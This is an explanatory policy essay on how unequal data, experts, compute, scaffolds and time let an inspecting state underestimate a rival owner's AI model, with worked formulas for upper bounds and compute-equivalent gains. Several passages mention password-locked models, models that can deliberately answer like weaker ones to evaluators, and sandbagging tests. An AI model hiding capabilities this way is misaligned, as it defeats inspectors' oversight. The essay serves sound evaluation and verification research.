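# Unequal resources for post-training elicitation: a state that owns an AI model and a party that inspects it

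## What is post-training elicitation, and why would a state do it to another state's model?

Post-training elicitation means improving an artificial intelligence (AI) model after its main training to find out how much it can do. Methods include further training on chosen examples, better instructions, software that gives the model tools, and more computing power used on each task. AI companies do this to their own models before release, and outside evaluators do it by arrangement with the companies. A state might do it to another state's model to check whether the other state is keeping an agreement.

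Suppose two states agree that neither will hold a model able to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. One of them, the owner, has a model that may be close to this limit. ("Owner" here includes the companies and agencies that work for the state.) The other state's inspectors test the model on a series of practice networks, and it breaks into few of them. This shows how the model performs when the inspectors run it, but the agreement concerns what the owner can do with it. The owner can train the model further on records of real intrusions, have its best security specialists guide that training, and let the model work on a single target for weeks. To learn whether the model is within the limit, the inspectors have to attempt the same improvements themselves. If they do this less well than the owner could, they will underestimate the model's capability.

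An owner might also cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a model whose dangerous skill appears only when the user enters a password, so ordinary tests would not reveal it. But inspectors who are short of data, experts or time can underestimate a model even when its owner hides nothing.

### One model, from first training to test

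The owner's model starts as a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, engineers run the network on an enormous collection of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. For a leading model, this takes thousands of specialised chips and several months. The pre-trained model can continue almost any document, including one about breaking into computers. But it is not yet much use for breaking into them, because it may respond to a request to attack a computer system with more requests of the same kind, as if completing a list.

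Everything the owner does afterwards to improve the model is post-training. Much of it is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, people (or another model) write examples, each with a task *x* and a good answer *y*. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the sum of log p(*y* | *x*) over all the examples, where p(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model assigns to the answer given the task. For the model in the treaty case, the examples might be step-by-step records of specialists getting into a network.

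Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts instead of on written answers. The model attempts each task many times, a grader scores every attempt (a program could check whether the model reached a protected file), and the algorithm makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely, with the aim of raising the expected score. A model can learn techniques this way that no specialist has written down, but it takes a great many attempts and a grader that is hard to fool. If no attempt succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce, which is one reason developers often begin with worked examples.

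Post-training usually also teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. An inspector who tests the public version may therefore record a refusal where the same model without that training would have completed the task.

By itself, the model only produces text. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around it that turns that text into action. It gives the model a description of the target, runs the command the model writes, returns the result, and prompts it for the next command, while keeping notes the model can consult later. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) points out that scaffolding can change performance significantly while the underlying model stays the same. Inference compute is the computing power used while the model works on a task, and increasing it doesn't change the weights either.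 The owner can let the model reason at greater length before each command, or run a hundred attempts in parallel and keep the one that works.

Elicitation is the attempt to combine all this to get the model's best performance on a task. The owner uses the same methods to build a product or a weapon, so it makes sense to compare how well each side applies them. Suppose an agreement sets the limit at breaking into 50 of 100 practice networks. The inspectors get the model into 35, the owner's team could get it into 60, and the best feasible effort by anybody would reach 70. The model therefore breaks the agreement in its owner's hands, but the inspectors find no violation. The elicitation gap is the difference between what the test drew out and what the best feasible effort would draw out, which here is 35 networks. The owner-inspector gap is the difference between what the two parties each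 get from the same model, which here is 25.

An inspection's findings can also become outdated. Harack and colleagues note that small changes to a trained model take relatively little computing power, and that users usually keep discovering what a model can do for months after its release.

### What each level of access allows

How much of this an inspector can attempt depends first on how much access to the model the owner allows. Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels, which the table below restates from an inspector's point of view.

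| Access | What the inspector can do | Elicitation this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send the model queries and read its outputs; sometimes also read its written reasoning, switch off safety filters, or query a version without refusal training | Prompting, the inspector's own scaffold, repeated attempts |
| Grey-box | Also fine-tune the model on the inspector's own data through an interface, change how it selects its words, and see the probabilities behind each output | Supervised fine-tuning on examples that the inspector brings |
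| White-box | Work on the weights: read and change the model's internal states, and fine-tune towards an objective of the inspector's choosing | Any training method the inspector can devise, and a search for hidden skills inside the network |

Other writers define black-, grey- and white-box access differently. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), who adapted the three terms from software testing, count fine-tuning as white-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning under a fourth heading, "outside-the-box" access, together with training data, source code and documents. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, a grey-box investigator has logs and system settings but no access to the model's internals. A treaty that promised "grey-box access"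 without defining it could leave the two sides with different ideas of whether the inspectors may do any training. Its drafters would do better to list the permitted operations.

States will also care about a variant that Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, which lets an inspector run any process it likes on the model, but only indirectly and without being able to copy the weights. An owner is likely to fear copying when the inspector is a rival, and keeping the weights on the owner's machines does not fully remove the risk. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders worked out details of a model's architecture from output probabilities alone, and they warn that access to the internals makes this kind of reverse engineering easier.

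### Five resources, and three kinds of inspector

Permission to fine-tune a model is of little use to an inspector who has no data to train it on. What either side can do with its access depends on five resources: proprietary data, domain experts, compute, scaffolds and time. In the cyber case, proprietary data means records of real intrusions, graded practice tasks and logs of how people use the model. Domain experts write examples and can tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Compute is needed for fine-tuning and for long or repeated runs. Engineers need months to adjust scaffolds to a particular model. Time limits how much either side can use the other four, and outside evaluators of company models have often had only days. The owner will usually have more of each resource, but how much more depends on who is inspecting.

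The best-equipped inspector would be a rival state with its own frontier laboratories, as the United States and China would be to each other. It has chips, working scaffolds, and engineers who post-train comparable models every day, but it lacks the owner's data and long experience with this particular model. It may also hesitate to use its best training data and scaffolds on the owner's computers, since doing so could reveal them. The owner has reason to be suspicious too. Harack and colleagues imagine an inspector using secret test questions to find out whether a military model can recognise a certain camouflage pattern, which could expose a weakness in the owner's forces. An owner worried about this will want to vet every test, which slows the inspector down and gives the owner advance notice of what will be tested.

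A state without frontier laboratories would have to rent compute and hire people who learned elicitation elsewhere. Its advantage is political because, as Harack and colleagues suggest, assessors from neutral states might obtain somewhat more access to private code and data than either party would grant the other. Such an inspector could have deeper access than a rival state would, but be less able to use it.

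The third kind, an international agency, has a precedent in nuclear arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects on behalf of many states, with the direct checks that the United States and the Soviet Union made on each other. A standing AI agency could keep its staff and tools between inspections and compare models from several owners. But it would have no frontier model of its own to practise on, and it would depend on member states for experts and computing power. The members best able to help would often be the ones whose models it inspects, so they would have reason to withhold their best methods.

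### Where capability tests stand in plans for verification

Most proposed agreements "largely rely on controlling the hardware" (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026) rather than starting from capability, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would forbid any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. It would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The draft acknowledges that such a limit weakens over time, because the same amount of training computation produces more capability every year as algorithms and data improve, so it also restricts research.

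An earlier MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), gives capability tests a larger role. They consider how the American and Chinese governments could check each other, and examine three policy goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not running a large training job, and verifying that evaluations of models are genuine. They include the third because tests measure progress in capability more directly than counting computing operations does. They say a sound evaluation has to examine the right model, protect both sides' secrets, and measure what it is meant to measure. They mainly discuss the first two requirements, for which they see technical solutions, such as sealed areas of a chip that run only code both parties have approved.

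They are much less hopeful about the third. They list a lack of resources or access among the reasons evaluators may miss a model's highest capability, and they think it may be impossible to prove that elicitation was sufficient once systems are advanced enough. If a test needs fine-tuning, they suggest sending inspectors to a data centre that both sides trust.

Harack and colleagues cover more kinds of agreement, from sharing knowledge to preparing for emergencies. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. To verify a rule about a model's behaviour, they would combine three checks: a review of the training plan, proof that the owner trained the model according to that plan, and an evaluation of the result. They do not address the content of such rules. In their appendix on evaluation, they assume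 secure testing facilities but still expect substantial difficulty, and they treat any measured capability as a lower bound.

In a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker and colleagues propose a scheme in which the owner declares its large uses of AI chips and the inspector confirms that the declarations are true and complete. The inspector draws on six largely independent layers of evidence, which range from security features inside chips to whistleblowers. Capability tests have a small role, since testing whether a declared model has the properties that the rules require is one of four sub-goals, and the paper does not cover how to improve the tests. Baker and colleagues defend this exclusion by observing that a state could have a perfect set of tests and no way to run them confidentially. It is just as possible that inspectors could run a perfectly confidential test on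 the right model and still fail to elicit capabilities that its owner can.

The scheme also covers only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Some fine-tuning needs far less computing power, so an owner could raise a model's capability after an inspection without crossing that threshold.

### Why the evidence comes from companies

No state has yet opened a closed frontier model to a rival's inspectors. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought it might produce a system for the two governments to notify each other of incidents, but did not expect comprehensive governance. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the governments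 to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such an exchange would fall far short of admitting inspectors.

Measurements of the owner-inspector gap therefore have to come mostly from AI companies and the outside evaluators who test their models, with the company standing in for the state that owns the model. Those evaluators often have only black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes even that as up to the developer. Some evaluators are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot that the institute ran with the company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using chip security features to keep an evaluation confidential.

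The comparison with states is imperfect and could err in either direction. A company that invites evaluators in generally wants the test to work, and Scher and Thiergart observe that external evaluations today rest almost entirely on trust that the developer is not acting as an adversary. Rival states would lack that trust, and access would probably be narrower. But a rival with its own frontier laboratories would bring far more compute and experience than a small non-profit evaluator, so a gap measured against such an evaluator may overstate the gap a great power would face. The company figures are probably a closer guide for a neutral state or a new agency.

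## Why does a weaker inspector learn less about the upper limit?

Inspectors who get a model to break into 35 of 100 practice networks know that the owner could get it to break into at least 35. To set an upper limit, they also need to know how much the owner's additional resources would add.

### The argument in symbols

Let P(m, r) be the best performance that a party with resources r can get from model m on a fixed set of tasks. Here r covers all five resources, including what the party's staff know about post-training. Write r_I for the inspector's resources and r_O for the owner's. If the owner has at least as much of everything, then

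P(m, r_O) ≥ P(m, r_I).

The owner can do at least as well as the inspector because it could repeat the inspector's procedure and leave its other resources unused. More training can make a model worse at some things, as Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, where reinforcement learning on mathematics sometimes lowered scores on other tasks. But an owner that sees this happen can go back to the earlier version, so extra resources don't lower the best result it can get.

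The inequality makes the inspector's result a lower bound. For an upper bound, the inspector needs a second number, D, and a good reason to believe that the owner-inspector gap is no larger than D. Then

P(m, r_I) ≤ P(m, r_O) ≤ P(m, r_I) + D.

The test measures P(m, r_I) but not D. Suppose two models both reach 35 networks with the inspector's resources, but with the owner's resources one reaches 36 and the other 60. The inspector would record the same result for both. The fewer resources the inspector has, the larger D must be, and the less the inspector learns about what the owner can do.

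A rival state inspecting the model might have a scaffold or training data that the owner lacks, and so could do better than the owner on some tasks. Its result would still be a lower bound on the best feasible effort, but the owner might truthfully reply that it could not match that result. Company testing has the same complication. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that a third party with a better harness or more compute can exceed the developer's own figure.

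*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but, with current methods, not upper bounds. The formula leads to a slightly weaker conclusion, because an inspector with independent evidence for D can state an upper bound, though that bound is only as reliable as the evidence.

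Outside evaluators of company models get some of this evidence from the company. When METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, many of its checks against badly underestimating the model relied on OpenAI's assurance that METR had not missed any elicitation techniques. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" had also made METR more confident in its measurements of GPT-5. Relying on the company is reasonable when it wants the evaluation to succeed, but a rival state's inspectors would be relying on the owner's word about what they came to check.

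D also depends on whether the model cooperates. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, represents a model and its evaluator by the distinctions each can draw between inputs. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator can, and perhaps more, can ignore the extra ones and answer as a less capable model would, and the evaluator can't tell the two apart. A model that can't distinguish two inputs must answer both the same way, and an evaluator who can distinguish them will notice. Mahran therefore proves that passing a test certifies a minimum ability to draw distinctions and never a maximum. Being able to draw a distinction is necessary for a task that depends on it, though it may not be enough. So any D that inspectors derive from the model's behaviour alone assumes that the model is not hiding anything.

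### Testers who stand in for someone else

Some writers nevertheless treat elicitation as a way to find an upper bound. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a Redwood Research post by Josh Clymer, describes a capability evaluation in four steps. The developer chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code each month. It then builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one, elicits the model's performance on it, and extrapolates from the result to the original risk.

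The elicitation step gives an upper bound if the testers are at least as able to get dangerous behavior from the model as the people they stand in for. Clymer calls this human-bounding elicitation. He treats the possibility that the model itself behaves differently after deployment as a separate problem. In his example, a team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and individually more skilled than the terrorists, so if they can't get the model to do something dangerous, the terrorists probably can't either. The contractors are not better than the whole open-source community, but they can use whatever it publishes, just as the terrorists can. Clymer says that judging such a test involves "a comparison of labor and skills".

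Let r_T be the testers' resources and r_A the adversary's. If r_T ≥ r_A, then P(m, r_A) ≤ P(m, r_T). This is the same inequality as before, but now the testers are the stronger party, so their result is an upper bound on the adversary's and they do not need D.

Companies test their models on this principle. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' safety policies partly on whether their elicitation is comprehensive enough to match the efforts of potential threat actors. One policy scored 75% on this criterion, and the reviewers wanted more detail about the resources it assumed those actors would have. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time, which is P(m, r), instead of what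 the model can do in the abstract. For a company, r usually describes an actor with fewer resources than its own testers.

A company that tests its own model can use the result to set an upper limit on what weaker outsiders could get the model to do. An inspector needs to set that limit for the owner, who usually has more labour and skill than the inspector. Even if inspectors copied the company's elicitation procedure exactly and got the same result, it would not support the same conclusion about the owner.

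The comparison can also change over time. Clymer doubts that a developer could assemble testers equal to the whole machine-learning research community, whose methods may keep improving after the test. He suggests forecasting the improvements and repeating the evaluation as methods advance. Repeated evaluations let the developer notice a dangerous improvement and respond, he adds, as long as the software stays secure on the developer's servers. An inspector can repeat its tests too, but server security only prevents theft, and the owner could apply a new method the day after the inspectors leave. The owner also doesn't have to publish the method, so the inspectors can't keep up by reading the literature as the contractors do.

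Forecasting may help with some resources more than others. Goemans and colleagues consider it most promising for inference compute, where researchers are starting to find regular relations between compute and performance. They think gains from scaffolds are harder to extrapolate. They say even the present effect of restricted assets, such as classified data and government-held expertise, is difficult to estimate. A state owner is likely to have such assets, and the inspector will probably know least about how much they add.

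### What a hundredfold advantage is worth

The gap depends on both the ratio of the two budgets and how fast returns diminish. Considering only compute, suppose the owner has 100 times as much as the inspector. The table shows two invented models that each break into 40 of 100 networks when the inspector uses its full budget.

| Compute, as a multiple of the inspector's full budget | Networks, model with steady gains | Networks, model with flattening gains |
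|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 24 | 12 |
| 1/10 | 32 | 33 |
| 1 (the inspector) | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 48 | 41 |
| 100 (the owner) | 56 | 41 |

If gains are steady, each tenfold increase in compute adds 8 networks, so a hundredfold advantage gives the owner 16 more than the inspector. In general, the gap is b × log10(r_O/r_I), where b is the gain from a tenfold increase, and r_O and r_I are the owner's and inspector's resources, counting only compute. If gains flatten, the same hundredfold advantage gives the owner only about one more network. An inspector with a tenth of the owner's compute would therefore miss more networks under steady gains (8) than an inspector with a hundredth of it would miss under flattening gains.

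The inspector can look for signs of flattening by testing at several budgets. But in the example, its last tenfold budget increase adds 8 networks for one model and 7 for the other, and measurement error could easily hide that difference. The inspector can clearly tell the models apart only by including the lowest-budget run, which shows that the flattening model gains 21 networks in the first step and 7 in the next.

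Cheng and colleagues found a similar problem in real training. They trained two versions of an open model, Qwen3-14B-Base, by reinforcement learning, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted two curves to the first 200 training steps, one with steady gains per tenfold increase in compute and an S-shaped one that levels off. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When they continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the total compute, the mathematics-only version stayed closer to the steady curve, while the mixed version levelled off and the steady curve increasingly overpredicted its scores. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. If two such similar runs can diverge when compute nearly doubles, an inspector has little basis for predicting the effect of a hundredfold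 increase. However, these were university experiments on a modest model, and frontier training may be more regular.

A larger study gives inspectors more reason for optimism. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one hour's work by one AI chip. They described performance R after training compute C by an S-shaped curve:

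R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R_0 is the starting performance, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B the steepness of the curve. The flattening model in the table has R_0 = 0, A = 41, B = 1 and C_mid at one-fortieth of the inspector's budget. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

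But the ceiling depended on the training method. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, the estimated ceiling on the share of successful mathematics attempts rose from 0.52 to 0.61. They also found that a method that looks better with little compute can be worse with a lot. Several other common adjustments mainly changed how efficiently the model approached its ceiling, so an owner's private techniques will not always matter this much. Still, when the inspector's results level off, the inspector may have reached only the limit of its own method, and the model could improve further with the owner's. D therefore has to cover better methods as well as extra compute, and the inspector cannot learn from its own curve what methods it lacks would achieve.

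### Does the inspector need an upper bound at all?

An agreement that sets a limit seems to require less than this, because the inspector needs to know only which side of the limit the model is on. A rough measurement might be enough.

The owner's advantage is sometimes harmless. Take the limit of 50 networks again. If the inspectors get into 55, the model is over the limit however much more the owner could do. The advantage is also harmless if they get into 10 and have good evidence that the owner could add at most 30. But if they get into 35, the steady gains in the example would put the owner at 51, over the limit, while the flattening gains would put it at 36. If they get into 49, a gap of only one or two networks could put the model over the limit. In general, with a limit T, the inspectors can't tell which side the model is on when their result lies between T − D and T.

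Results in this range may be common. An owner who wants as much capability as the agreement allows has a reason to build models close to the limit, where even a small inequality matters. The inspectors could add D to their result as a safety margin, but then they would accuse some owners who had complied.

Inspectors who can't justify a firm value for D may still be able to estimate how likely their test was to expose a model over the limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to turn such an estimate into the weight of a negative result. Let q1 be the probability that the test elicits the dangerous behaviour if the model is over the limit, and q0 the probability that it does so if the model is within it. When the test elicits nothing, the odds that the model is over the limit are multiplied by

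(1 − q1) / (1 − q0).

If q1 equals q0, a negative result does not change the odds. In one of Kaur's illustrations, q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.1, so a single failed campaign divides the odds by nine. If each prompt in a standard test set succeeds one time in a thousand against the more dangerous model and half as often against the safer one, about 4,400 prompts would have to fail to provide the same evidence.

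Suppose two inspectors start with even odds that a model is over the limit, and that a model within the limit never produces a false alarm (q0 = 0). If a strong inspector with a 90% chance of exposing a violation finds nothing, the probability of a violation falls from 50% to about 9%. If a weak inspector with a 30% chance finds nothing, it falls only to about 41%. These invented figures show why two reports of "no violation found" can deserve very different levels of trust.

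Repeating the test may not help the weak inspector much. Kaur raises the ratio to the power n for n independent attempts, but an inspector who lacks a technique lacks it in every attempt, so the failures aren't independent. The inspector also has to estimate q1. Clymer discusses one approach, in which developers train a model to underperform and check whether elicitation recovers the ability they know it has. He notes that this can test recovery only up to a level of performance the developers can already observe. An inspector could therefore pass every such test and still not know how often it would miss a capability that only the owner's resources can bring out.

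## How are gains from post-training converted into training compute?

A gap of 25 practice networks can't be compared directly with gaps on other tests, and an agreement might cover chemistry or persuasion as well as computer intrusion. Researchers have the same problem when they compare improvements on different benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), since five extra points may be a large gain on one and trivial on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) suggest training compute as a common unit. Models trained with more compute generally do better on a wide range of tasks, so one can measure any enhancement by the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement.

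They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain, and calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance p without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C and given the enhancement.
3. Estimate C', the training compute a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C' by C.

The training runs should be compute-optimal, meaning that no cheaper run would have reached the same performance. Otherwise the comparison partly reflects wasteful training.

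Suppose a model breaks into 20 practice networks before a round of fine-tuning and 34 after it. If a model trained with five times the compute would reach 34 without the fine-tuning, the gain is 5. Where performance rises by a steady s points for every tenfold increase in training compute, there is a formula:

C'/C = 10^((p* − p)/s).

In the example, s is 20, and 10^(14/20) is about 5. Davidson and colleagues used the same reasoning for a technique in which a second model, called a verifier, scores answers to mathematics problems. Training the verifier on human judgements of each reasoning step, instead of on final answers alone, added 8 points. A model with about 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher on the same test, so 8 points correspond to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

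### What the published gains look like

Davidson and colleagues took results from the papers that introduced each technique rather than running their own experiments. Those papers seldom tested enough model sizes to locate C', but often a small model with the enhancement had beaten a much larger one without it. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters (weights) used a verifier to choose among 100 answers and outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. C' must then be more than 26 times C, but the result doesn't show how much more. Most of their figures are lower bounds for this reason. The table gives some of them.

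| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain of thought: prompting a model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
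| LATS: an agent that searches through possible actions | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
| Verification: a verifier picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Data cleaning: fine-tuning on carefully prepared scientific papers | About 5 in science and engineering, more than 67 in mathematics | About 10% | 1 |
| Data cleaning with majority voting: the same, then submitting the most common of many answers | More than 6 in science and engineering, more than 2,000 in mathematics | About 10% | More than 16 and more than 64 |
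| InstructGPT: training on human examples and preferences | More than 3,900 at following instructions, more than 130 on some language tests, none on many others | About 0.31% | 1 |

The InstructGPT figure of 3,900 is too high as a measure of capability, because it comes from human raters' preferences, which the reinforcement learning had optimised. Most of the other techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20.

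### What a poor inspector could afford

Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. A small state or an international agency could afford either amount. High inference costs matter less to an inspector than to a company with millions of users, because the inspector only has to demonstrate a capability on a limited set of tasks. Judging by the 2023 figures, a lack of compute would seldom have stopped a poor inspector from copying a technique it already knew about.

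These figures leave out labour. Training the step-by-step verifier took only about 0.001% of the original compute, but it required 800,000 human judgements. At five seconds each, that is more than 1,100 hours of work by people who can follow the mathematics.

These figures also leave out the experiments that led to the successful run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These shares cover all of a company's model development, but if post-training follows the same pattern, finding a good method and applying it once costs roughly four to ten times as much as applying it alone.

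A company behind the frontier might avoid much of this expense by learning from the leaders what works. Denain and Wu find the evidence for this inconclusive, because MiniMax's higher share fits the idea and Z.ai's doesn't. An inspector could similarly save money on published techniques, but it would have to rediscover the owner's private ones at closer to the full cost of developing them.

### From a ratio to months

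Suppose that, on the same benchmark, the owner's enhancements improve performance as much as multiplying training compute by 20 would, and the inspector's as much as multiplying it by 5. Both start from the same model, so the original compute C cancels out and the gap is 20/5, a factor of 4. The model performs for the owner as if it had been trained with four times the compute that its performance for the inspector would suggest.

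To apply this factor to a treaty limit, the inspector has to convert it back into the units of the test, which here are the number of networks the model gets into. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 networks, a factor of 4 adds 20 × log10(4), or about 12. An inspector that gets the model into 40 networks should then expect the owner to get it into about 52, which is over the limit of 50 in the earlier example.

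The factor can also be expressed as time. If training compute grows by a factor g each year, a gap of G corresponds to

12 × log(G)/log(g) months.

According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard by the research organisation Epoch AI (updated November 2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, a factor of 4 in training compute equals about ten months of growth, or between nine and twelve months across the confidence interval. If training compute is the only thing that has changed, the inspector gets roughly as much from today's model as the owner could have got from a frontier model ten months ago.

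The ten-month figure assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year, but that trend follows the largest training runs, which do not always produce the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. At that pace, a factor of 4 would take more than three years. Better algorithms would shorten the time. If they cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third every year while training compute grew fivefold, a factor of 4 would be worth only about six months. A commenter on the forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* considers a threefold yearly saving too low for developers who are catching up with the frontier, but doubts the much higher figures discussed there. The factor of 4 is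 therefore more informative than the ten months, and an inspector who reports a gap in months should also give the growth rate used.

The example divides 20 by 5, which only works if both numbers are estimates rather than lower bounds. If the owner's gain is "more than 20" and the inspector's is "more than 5", the true values could be 200 and 6, which is about a 33-fold gap. They could also be 21 and 40, which would put the inspector ahead.

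### Where the unit misleads

A gain on one task may not carry over to another. Toolformer could use a translation system but showed no significant improvement at translation. Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate for chain of thought, using data from newer models on eight sets of questions. On seven of them the gain was between 1.2 and 2, compared with more than 9 in the table. They attribute the drop partly to the tasks, which were mostly less mathematical, and partly to the older models used for the first estimate. The largest of those had too little training for its size, which made scaling up look less useful than it was and chain of thought look better by comparison. An inspector who wants to know about network intrusion learns little from a gain on mathematics problems.

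On the eighth set, chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, yet the method gave a gain of 0.05, which would mean that chain of thought was harmful. The figure was meaningless because the method assumes that extra training helps, and without chain of thought the larger model had done worse than the smaller one.

The measure fails in the opposite direction when extra training helps only a little, because a small s in the formula makes the gain enormous. Fitting a steady curve to the results for data cleaning with majority voting gave a gain of 1,200,000 on one mathematics benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues regard some of their estimates from this fit as implausibly high. A very high gain may be due more to the weakness of extra training than to the strength of the enhancement. Researchers who introduce new techniques also have a reason to choose benchmarks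 on which those techniques do well.

Some tasks have no C'. A language model without a scaffold can't run commands on a network, however much training it has had, so the gain from its first scaffold is undefined. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent design with another instead. An inspector could similarly take its own scaffold as the baseline and ask how much more training the model would need, with that scaffold, to match the owner's result.

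Extra training may not be able to replace a scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained "student" models to do without a scaffold what "teacher" models did with one. Students of the same size as their teachers never caught up. Larger students, longer chains of thought and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also gives a theoretical reason. If an unproven assumption about the limits of certain kinds of computation holds, models that reason only briefly cannot reproduce everything a scaffold can do by running a search. A model may therefore need more room to reason, as well as more training, to do without the scaffold.

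The gain also depends on the size of the model. Larger models often benefit more from an enhancement, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) accounts for this by treating the gain as a function of compute, f(C). A new training method then needs only C/f(C) to match what the old method achieves with C, and a single multiplier is the value of the function at one point. Davidson and colleagues likewise calculated each gain at the scale used in the original paper and avoided extrapolating it to larger models. An inspector could not assume that a gain of 5 on a small open model would still be 5 on the owner's largest model.

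An inspector also cannot multiply the gains of separate techniques to get their combined gain. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when several enhancements serve the same task, though they found few studies that report results both separately and together. One of their examples is AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. Its developers added six techniques in turn to a model with a billion parameters, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the six slightly lowered the score when added. Together, the six techniques improved performance about as much as a sixfold increase in training compute would have.

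The 20 and the 5 in the worked example therefore have to describe each side's complete set of methods. If the inspector lacks a technique that would be worth a factor of 4 by itself, it may lose less than that, because its other techniques already provide some of the same benefit.

### Estimates for reasoning models

The techniques in the table come from work on models released from 2020 to 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced its o1 series, the first "reasoning models". Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

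Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measures this advance in the same unit. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's models, then used it to estimate how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed to match o1. On a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimated multiples ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

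A gain of 10 is about the same as the gains from many of the techniques Davidson and colleagues reviewed, but it applies more widely. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement. The gain still varied with the task. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was four times as large on competition mathematics as on the science questions.

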